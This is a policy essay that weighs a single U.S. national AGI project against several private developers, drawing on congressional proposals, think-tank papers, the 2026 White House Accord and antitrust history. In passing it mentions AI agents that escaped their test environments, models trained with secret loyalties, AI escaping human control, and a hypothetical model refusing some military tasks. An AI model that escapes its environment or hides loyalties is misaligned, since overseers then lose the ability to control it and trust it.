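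Most of these judgments follow Dubach, who last updated his assessment in August, and *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a scorecard for which Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis. On problem-solving, Dubach cites GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the best score rose from about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94% by May 2026.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology did much better than his forecasts about government. This weakens his argument, because he expected officials to take charge once they saw what AI could do. In November 2025 the Trump administration did explicitly borrow his Manhattan Project comparison in its order for the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on AI for science. But a month later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China in return for a 25% payment. An American-backed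 data center was also being built in the United Arab Emirates, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building such centers in dictatorships.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would act late and then all at once, as it did when Covid arrived in 2020, so he could still turn out to be right after two quiet years. But those years make it hard to accept his description of the project as inevitable. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that by treating AI as a national-security emergency, he makes the dangerous race he predicts more likely.

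### What the congressional commission recommended

The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The proposal was the top item among the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

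Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* quotes the commission's two proposed actions. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI products a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before other orders.

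The commission's reasons were mostly about China in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that it described the two countries as "neck and neck", but the phrase covered emerging technologies as a group, with each country ahead in some of them. The commission also pointed to China's state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies, according to SpaceNews. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, was more specific. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries that exploit new technology first often shift the balance of power (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*).

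It is unclear whether China is racing in this sense. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* saw little sign of it in 2026, citing low Chinese spending and Beijing's efforts to help the Chinese chip maker Huawei by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. This is only a forum comment, but Helberg didn't give Reuters any evidence for his claim either.

The commission left out most of what would make this a single national project. Tong notes that it gave no specific investment strategy. Its recommendation doesn't name an agency to run the program or specify who would own the models. It also refers to companies in the plural and doesn't call for them to merge. Congress could adopt both actions and the country could still have five frontier developers. All five could have the DX rating, so it wouldn't determine which of them gets scarce chips first.

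### Apollo as the better model

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) responded directly to the commission. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They support a large national program, but they want it to resemble the Apollo Moon program, which was public and civilian and produced technologies with many uses, rather than the Manhattan Project, which was secret, military and devoted to one weapon. Both programs cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equal to about $100 billion today.

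Chessen and Martell mainly argue that AI is more like electricity than like a bomb. A country benefits when hospitals, schools, companies and the armed forces all use it well, and people won't use what they don't trust. They offer nuclear power as a warning. It has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but the public associated it with nuclear weapons and its growth slowed dramatically. They expect a secret military AI project to make the public suspicious of AI in the same way.

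An Apollo-style program would pay for AI education and for advisers who help small businesses, as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would fund uses of AI in health care and government, safety research and a national collection of data. It would also support technical approaches that companies neglect, so that China couldn't surprise the United States with a better one. Diplomacy with China would aim to prevent an escalating race.

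Aschenbrenner's best reply is that this program solves a slower problem. If superintelligence could give one country military dominance within a year or two, help for small businesses would come too late to matter. Chessen and Martell themselves accept part of the case for secrecy. They call expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft, so even their open program would have to keep the weights secure.

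They also warn that a Manhattan-style race would favor China, which is very good at building infrastructure and expands its power generation five times faster than the United States. But their own program includes a rapid expansion of American energy production, so the United States would still be competing with China at building infrastructure. Their point about trust is stronger, because it holds even if the United States outbuilds China. It doesn't settle who should own the laboratories, though, since an open, civilian program could work with five private developers or with one public one.

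### The Army as builder and guard

*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps the Manhattan name but proposes something milder. The paper, by Army general Jake Kwon and CSIS's Benjamin Jensen, focuses on the Army's less famous role in the original project. Scientists designed the bomb, but the Army Corps of Engineers built Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, and Army counterintelligence officers guarded them.

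Kwon and Jensen don't think AI needs secret cities. The basic mathematics is public, and progress depends on data, chips and many companies that adapt models to different uses. The Army would support these companies. It could speed up contracting, open its bases to privately financed data centers, and call up engineers from the Reserve and National Guard for short periods of construction work.

New security teams would combine counterintelligence agents, data scientists and cyber defense specialists, and would show companies how foreign spies work. They would also have to manage how adversaries see the effort, so that it doesn't speed up an arms race.

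Kwon and Jensen want the Army to use AI widely, including for planning and supply. They would test how well models handle military tasks and measure how much better soldiers perform with them. A general who proposes a larger role for the Army has an obvious interest, but most of these tasks fit what the Army already does, and none requires a takeover. If security and construction are what private companies lack, the Army could provide both and leave the companies separate.

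### How the government could create one

A contract is the gentlest way to form a single national project. Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the AI laboratories to look like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes cloud providers. Researchers wouldn't have to become soldiers or civil servants. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a developer that refused could continue on its own.

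If companies refused to join a national project, the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that, besides making companies accept defense contracts, the President could use the act to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used this power to claim most of the advanced chips, it would have an effective monopoly on training frontier models, though the companies would keep their names and shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act allows this but notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Pentagon has since threatened to use the act against a developer, though not to create a national project.

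The companies might also agree to merge. Aschenbrenner puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks, which suggests he expects some pressure. He cites as precedent the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, but giving up their independence would be a far bigger concession. Google and Meta would also have to separate their laboratories from businesses that share their chips. The voluntary agreements that Frazier and Rozenshtein favor would be much easier to arrange.

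Finally, the government could buy the developers. At its valuation of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost more than six times the annual federal research and development budget of about $200 billion, or as much as 13 years of spending at the rate of the Apollo program. The government would also have to buy OpenAI, make offers for three laboratories inside larger companies, and pay for new data centers.

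Even if the government did not buy the AI companies, a budget the size of Apollo's would not be enough for a national project. OpenAI and its partners plan to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than Apollo or the Manhattan Project cost annually in today's terms. A national project would need private capital or the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects from Congress.

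### Safety rules for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise. She asks what would make a government project less dangerous if it happened, and proposes seven safety features:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones.
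2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
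5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow rival countries' progress and prepare for events such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a future agreement on limiting AI, possibly with controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits how much of the research AI systems may do without human supervision.

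She developed the list with help from semi-structured interviews, in which a researcher prepares questions but lets the conversation move away from them. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. These interviews are a good way to collect ideas, but they can't show that the features would work together, and AI safety specialists are likely to favor caution.

Several features have precedents. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Her pause protocol resembles the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

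After a pause, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe. Nuclear regulators similarly expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make such a case for AI much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

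A single project has a safety advantage because it could set one threshold for everybody, whereas competing companies may relax their safeguards to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to do this if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. But competition with China would continue, and she expects it to tempt the project's leaders to accept some risk when test results are unclear.

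Hastings-Woodhouse's project also differs in purpose from the commission's. The commission wanted to race to AGI, while she wants leaders who are willing to abandon the race if the evidence suggests they can't win it safely. A government that adopted all seven features might therefore lose some of the speed that made centralization attractive.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that good management would be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They rate a national project as safer than today's lightly regulated companies against misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. But they rate it as worse for the risk of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime, and no better for the risk of losing control of the AI. These ratings are judgments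 rather than measurements. In making them, Barnett and Scher treat protecting a model from theft and making it do what its owners want as separate problems. Aschenbrenner's argument tends to combine the two, though solving the first doesn't solve the second.

### Public ownership after a market failure

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders also want the government to take over frontier developers, but for almost opposite reasons. They published their proposal, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, in August 2026. They suspect that the two companies will never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are almost as good. If investors gave up on the companies, the government would take them over to save products that many people find useful.

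Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research would go to public laboratories under congressional oversight, while the computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility. The models would be open, and the laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and limit training to what the public benefit justifies. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy, trillions of dollars and the fastest possible progress. The two proposals share little except public ownership, so support for one shouldn't count as support for the other.

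The condition Schneier and Sanders set hasn't been met, at least for Anthropic, given its valuation. If it were met, keeping the staff would be difficult. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave, which raises the problem Lockwood identified with public AI. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which would still have their own laboratories, could hire those researchers. The United States would then have publicly owned AI developers but no single national project.

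## The case for several private developers working with the government

The main alternative to a single national project is to leave frontier AI with several private developers, while the government buys their models, reviews some of them and limits what the companies may do. The United States already does roughly this. Defenders think competition among the developers makes them faster and more inventive, and that a government takeover would destroy much of what it was meant to acquire.

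### What rivalry adds

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees competition as a way to discover what nobody knows in advance. He points out in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the public hadn't heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. Officials choosing which firms to support then would probably have overlooked them.

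Thierer also expects companies under government control to compete for officials' favor instead of for customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to deal with the board's problems in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. But the board regulated private airlines without owning them, so the same problem could arise if the government works closely with a few approved AI developers, even if it never owns one.

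AI research is uncertain enough for the argument about discovery to matter. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, describes experiments that work brilliantly for reasons nobody can explain. Developers have no settled method, so they bet on research approaches, and the effects can last for years. OpenAI invested early in models that reason through a problem before answering, and jhallard thinks this still showed in its math and science results in early 2026. Five developers making different bets are more likely to find a good approach than one laboratory making a single bet. A national project could run competing teams, but the same leaders would decide which teams to close.

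Rivalry also gives developers a reason to hurry. According to jhallard, they overtake each other on benchmarks within weeks. Even a small lead in coding models helps a developer, because its own engineers use those models to build the next ones.

In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nationalization would give competitors the lead. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb but notes that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software.

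If private companies also build the best Chinese models, private ownership can't explain why the United States is ahead. The American advantage in chips may explain more of the lead. This is a problem for people who present private enterprise as America's special advantage, such as the technology trade group NetChoice, which says, "We cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state." Cowen's narrower point still holds, since neither country has a public laboratory that matches its best private ones.

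Having several developers also spreads experts across rival companies, which have a reason to examine each other's systems and expose problems. If there were only one project, most people with the skills to notice wrongdoing would work for it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They worry especially that somebody could train secret loyalties into a model, so that it covertly serves that person. Rivals are an imperfect safeguard because they can't inspect models that a competitor keeps to itself, but they can still test its public products and hire its former employees.

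### What a seized laboratory would lose

The government could seize a developer's chips and files, but not the knowledge in its researchers' heads. They learned much of it through practice and never wrote it down. Researchers can also leave easily, because California employers can't stop them from joining a competitor, and many are already rich. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard thought the company still hadn't caught back up with the top American laboratories.

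To show how coercion might go wrong, jhallard invents a sequel to the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon:

1. The government forces the company to supply an existing model on its own terms, but the model is out of date within a quarter.
2. It gets the latest model, finds that the model refuses some military tasks, and compels the company to retrain it.
3. Employees stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, so the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers resign within about a month.
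4. Investors start to worry about political risk, and the company struggles to pay for compute it ordered when money was easy to raise.
5. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Security clearances divide the staff, work slows further and customers leave.

At the end of the story, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Each step is plausible, but the scenario needs all of them to happen, and it assumes that researchers who resign have somewhere better to go. They would if the government coerced one developer and left its rivals alone, but this is less likely if it merged them all, as Aschenbrenner expects, because researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to join the project. Some might join willingly in a crisis, as physicists joined the Manhattan Project. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument against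 seizing a single company than against a national project that researchers support.

As jhallard acknowledges, the argument about losing staff has another limit, because every frontier laboratory is trying to automate its own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. If automation succeeds, a patient government could gain control later and lose less. The loss of staff is therefore a strong reason not to seize a laboratory now, but it becomes a weaker one with each year of progress in automation.

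### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare the two arrangements more carefully than most participants in this debate. They ask what would change if the West's separate efforts to build AGI became one, and how each change would affect the risks of AI escaping human control, China reaching AGI first, dangerous technology spreading, and a small group seizing power. They call the paper a rough research note. They rely on reasoning rather than measurement, and they don't try to calculate an overall risk.

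| What might change | Effect of having one project | What the effect depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing among Western developers | Probably less | Whether regulation could reduce it anyway, and whether rivals also compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Whether pooled chips help more than bureaucracy and lost innovation hurt, and how China responds |
| Concentration of power | More | How much power a few companies would gain anyway, and how well the project's designers limit it |
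| Security against theft | Unclear | How large the project is, and how hard others try to steal from it |

Overall, they find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but they tell readers who are very sure it would be good that they shouldn't be. They also question Aschenbrenner's hope that a single project could use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Politicians who create the project to beat China may find it hard to let it pause, even when it is far ahead.

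Their tentative best guess is that one project would be worse because it would concentrate power. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, whereas a company with competitors would lose customers if it did. The project would also be closer to the government than any single company is now, partly because a president with limited time would have only one project to deal with. Both changes would make it easier for a few people to use advanced AI to take control of the country.

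Congress could reduce the danger by limiting how the project uses its money, requiring it to be open about what its models can do, and letting many companies sell access to them. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project had become extremely powerful. The government could also repeal the rules, which would be easier than recreating four competitors.

Whether this argument should decide the matter depends on how likely the other dangers are. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want at below 10%, which they say is lower than many others believe. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for a project that could stop development, but would also need to believe that it would stop. Barnett and Scher gave a national project no advantage in their ratings for keeping AI under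 control, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Why one project isn't inevitable

Some supporters of a single project say it will happen anyway, so people should focus on designing it well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early planning would make sense if this were true, but they reject each reason they have heard for believing it.

One objection is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that two can survive if revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training costs $100 billion and the finished AI earns $250 billion, two developers could each pay for training, split the revenue and still make money. This assumes that total revenue stays the same, but competition would probably lower prices and reduce it, so a market that looks big enough for two developers might support only one. So far, though, the United States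 has five developers despite rising costs.

Another risk is that the leading developer automates its research, pulls far ahead and becomes too powerful for anyone to resist. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously but think the government could prevent it. The government could supervise the leader closely or make it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of older models, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips). Selling weights would slow a runaway leader, but every additional copy would need protection from theft.

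The last reason is that AI matters too much to national security for the government to leave it alone. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the government will be heavily involved, but contracts and partnerships with several companies would also give it a role. So far, the events of 2026 fit their view better than Aschenbrenner's.

They also suggest two designs between one project and several. In the first, a central organization would do only safety tests and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. It would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them through further training and sell them. In the second, several developers would continue to build their own models but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

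The pre-training design would preserve competition for customers but end it in pre-training, where developers still disagree about what works. The central organization would also have no customers of its own. According to jhallard, developers improve their next models with data from people who use the current ones, so the private companies would have to send that data back. The approval design would keep more of the present system, although the central body could become a bottleneck.

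### Control without ownership

Some analysts use the term soft nationalization for a gradual increase in government control over companies that remain mostly private. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that this has already begun. Without running a laboratory, the government can buy shares, become an important customer, decide where companies may export, or block actions it considers a threat to national security.

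Proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies attracted the most attention in 2026. In June, President Trump suggested a federal "partnership" with major AI companies that might give the public "pieces" of them, as the Cato Institute (2026) reported with disapproval. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

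Thierer fears that even a small government stake would let officials interfere. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in a dozen companies, including "golden shares", which carry special powers. It used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer worries that officials could similarly pressure AI companies over their models' output.

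Kalash has the same worry but thinks the government could hold shares safely if an independent public fund owned them without voting rights. That would address the problem at U.S. Steel, but it wouldn't remove the government's financial interest. At Anthropic's listing valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $65 billion, and an antitrust case or a strict safety rule could reduce its value. Kalash recognizes the conflict and wants a firm rule that public ownership never protects a company from regulators. He also warns that companies might offer shares as political insurance.

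Procurement gives the government influence without this conflict. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can compare products and prices and reward companies that meet its security requirements. It has less influence over companies that earn most of their money elsewhere.

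Security vetoes could weaken a developer's finances even when officials are trying only to make its model safer. According to a June 2026 commentary quoted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Every week that the government delays a release shortens this period.

Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration, but he still wants some government interference, mainly to prevent a government takeover. On his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), he writes that if officials feel they have no control, he expects the government to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants oversight that improves safety a little and gives officials both some control and the feeling of control. In *The AI arms race* (2026), he adds that the biggest danger is a US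 government that uses powerful AI without restraint and becomes "the bad guy".

In March, Cowen thought the country already had an informal version of this arrangement. Companies told national-security officials about their progress, and the threat of regulation encouraged them to release fairly safe products. He believed the system had worked but didn't expect it to last, because sooner or later somebody would demand a clear answer about what companies were allowed to do.

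### The White House Accord

The government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that legislation may follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu writes that the terms amounted to telling the companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

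Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the Accord, so it covers all five frontier developers. Nvidia also signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. This leaves two of the largest owners of AI chips outside the agreement.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's side. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. When Trump named them in October, the Force had no budget and no legal authority of its own. It adopted its charter later that month, Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

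Kupor defends the light approach in an interview with Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, perhaps as serious as those of government oversight. The Commerce Department separately runs voluntary reviews of new models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken part. The Force has 120 days to do its work, and its members disagree. Michael worries that regulation could slow development, while others in the administration want more oversight.

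On December 3, the Force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, the companies will form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have independent board members meet to review their compliance. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and not see a report for a year.

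The government's roles are also hard to separate. Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, and he has opened an investigation into both companies over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Kalash fears that public ownership would create this conflict, but it exists here without the government owning shares in either company. The conflict could encourage the companies to cooperate, or make them more careful about what they tell the Force.

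A dispute over cryptography is an early example of informal influence. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

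The agency seems to have gained part of what it wanted, although the companies may have acted for their own reasons. The White House said the recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If a future discovery did present one, a request might not be enough, because the government would have to persuade every developer able to make the same discovery, whereas it could order a single national project to act.

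### When companies and the country want different things

The case for private developers assumes that what earns them money is also good for the country. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease examine this assumption in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They draw on dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, researchers and officials to describe possible futures, but don't try to prove that one market structure is best.

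Gertz and Kilcrease find that a developer's reasons to invest in safety depend on who pays it. Businesses and government agencies tend to avoid risk, so they are likely to value secure and reliable models. Consumers often can't tell how safe a model is, and its misuse may harm other people. A developer can also use a model internally without selling it, for example to target advertisements. Outsiders may then know little about what the model can do.

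National and commercial interests also differ over exports. A company generally gains from selling to any customer who pays. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to keep most advanced compute in the United States and limit China's access to it, while encouraging other countries to use American infrastructure. Competition among developers won't produce this balance by itself and might make it harder to achieve, since a company that turns down a foreign customer may lose the sale to a rival.

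Developers' good intentions are a limited safeguard. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives co-opted OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had worried about what companies like Google would do with AI. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public after the model found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws. That decision is evidence against the most cynical version of this view, but it was voluntary, and no rule required the next developer to be as careful.

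Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a single dominant company could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power to protect national security. But in a more dispersed market, the government would find it harder to control access to powerful models, and developers would find it harder to agree on safety practices. Together, these risks support having more than one developer, but not as many as possible.

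Their remedies are meant to change what is profitable. The government could make companies legally responsible for harm, encourage insurance and buy only from developers that meet safety standards. It could also issue antitrust guidance on how much concentration is acceptable and when rivals may share safety information. Liability would work best for harms that a company could afford to pay for. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupted the company, because others would bear the remaining losses.

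Companies also can't provide everything AI development needs. In Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and Collins argue that the American way of developing AI may be reaching its limits, and they criticize the Trump administration for gutting vital electricity transmission projects. A developer can pay for a data center but still need the government's permission to connect it to enough power.

The Accord adopts only part of what Gertz and Kilcrease recommend. They want a law requiring companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, especially those from models used only inside the company. Under the Accord, a developer has promised a safety team, an auditor and a board review, but none of the reported commitments requires it to tell the government if the team finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

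## What past break-ups and consolidations show

Both sides of the antitrust dispute cite history, sometimes the same cases. The Justice Department spent more than a decade pursuing IBM before it dropped the case in 1982. Sitaraman, following the law professor Tim Wu, credits the lawsuit with making IBM cautious enough to leave room for Microsoft, Lotus and Apple. ITIF agrees that the lawsuit made IBM timid, but sees this as the start of the company's decline. Neither Sitaraman nor ITIF measures the lawsuit's effect, so it is hard to tell how much of either outcome it caused.

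Economists have measured the effects of three other cases, mostly by counting patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and it cites the earlier patents it builds on. Patents therefore give a rough idea of how much people in a field are inventing and whose work they use. The idea is only rough because many patents cover inventions that nobody sells.

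### Bell's free patents

In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. One subsidiary, Western Electric, made the equipment, and another, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Pentagon, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied hard to keep the company whole. The secretary of defense wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

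The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, as the Pentagon had wanted, but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with other patents from the same year and field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, when other companies began to build more on Bell's patents. Over five years, these companies cited Bell's patents about 17% more than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their use by 32%, and large, older companies by only about 6%.

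But all the gains came from outside telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had wanted to open up. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other manufacturers couldn't reach customers even with a free license.

The history of the transistor shows that licensees may also need to be taught how to use the technology. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, while the lawsuit was still pending, and held symposia to explain the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that a later cut in royalties had no additional effect. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits the licensing with creating the semiconductor industry.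 ITIF objects that foreign companies, such as Siemens and Ericsson, also got licenses.

Developers protect frontier AI mainly through secrecy and the cost of chips, so free patents would change little. The nearest equivalent would be an order to share model weights and training methods. If Bell is a guide, small companies that use AI in other industries would gain the most. New frontier developers would gain less because they would still need the chips. Explaining the methods would make the order more effective, but it would also help any Chinese developer that obtained the explanation.

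### The AT&T break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the Pentagon's lobbying failed. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms two years later. These firms could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been active with similar technologies in which it hadn't. The two groups followed the same trend until the breakup was announced, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than would be expected from the comparison, or 1,065 extra a year. The statistical uncertainty is wide, with a range of 7% to 31%. Inventors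 also tried a wider variety of approaches.

ITIF says Bell's break-up led to the decline of Bell Labs and let foreign companies dominate the equipment market. Bell's patenting did fall by about 107 patents a year, or 24%, but that loss is only about a tenth of the gain across the industry.

It is less clear what happened to Bell's best work. The number of its heavily cited patents rose, but the number of top patents fell when measured by the stock market's reaction to each one. Watzinger and Schnitzer explain that both measures have problems. More patenting in a field produces more citations for everybody, and new competitors could make a patent less valuable to AT&T without making the invention any worse.

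The study ends in 1990, so it can't rule out a slower decline. AT&T's equipment business and most of Bell Labs became a separate company, Lucent, in 1996. According to Lazonick and March, the business had over $20 billion in sales in 1995, grew by more than 17% a year until 1999, and was on the brink of bankruptcy in the crash of 2001 to 2003. It nearly doubled in size more than a decade after the break-up, which suggests that the break-up hadn't crippled it. Its strategy during the internet boom is at least as plausible a cause of its collapse. ITIF could still reply that Bell Labs had lost the monopoly income that paid for long-term research, and the patent counts before 1990 can't be used to refute that.

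ITIF has better evidence on foreign competition. Watzinger and Schnitzer leave foreign inventors out of their main result because a foreign company may just be patenting old technology in a new market. When they include foreign inventors, Americans account for 49% of the total increase and Japanese inventors for 41%. The Japanese increase was about 36%, although the estimate is very imprecise. At 1981 levels, the American and Japanese increases together would narrow the American lead, from about 44 Japanese patents for every 100 American ones to about 50.

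Trade in telecommunications equipment moved the same way. In 1978 the United States sold $1.1 billion more of it abroad than it bought, but by 1988 it was buying $2.6 billion more than it sold. The break-up can't be blamed for the whole change, because 1978 was well before it. But the long-run result counts against calling the AT&T break-up a success. When Atkinson (2020) wrote about the new 5G networks in *Who Lost Lucent?*, the companies competing with China's Huawei were Ericsson and Nokia, both European.

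The AT&T case shows that a court can break up a company with a million employees, a point John Kwoka and David Ndungu make in a recent paper, according to Northeastern University's *Professor Kwoka and MS Student David Ndungu Publish in CPI* (2026). Whether a similar split would help American AI depends on whether anything is blocking competitors. AT&T had refused to connect rivals to its network, and the break-up ended this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent chips to rival AI developers, so separating their clouds would give competitors much less new access. If the three companies began to refuse rivals or overcharge them, the AT&T case would be a far better guide.

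### Xerox and the Japanese copier makers

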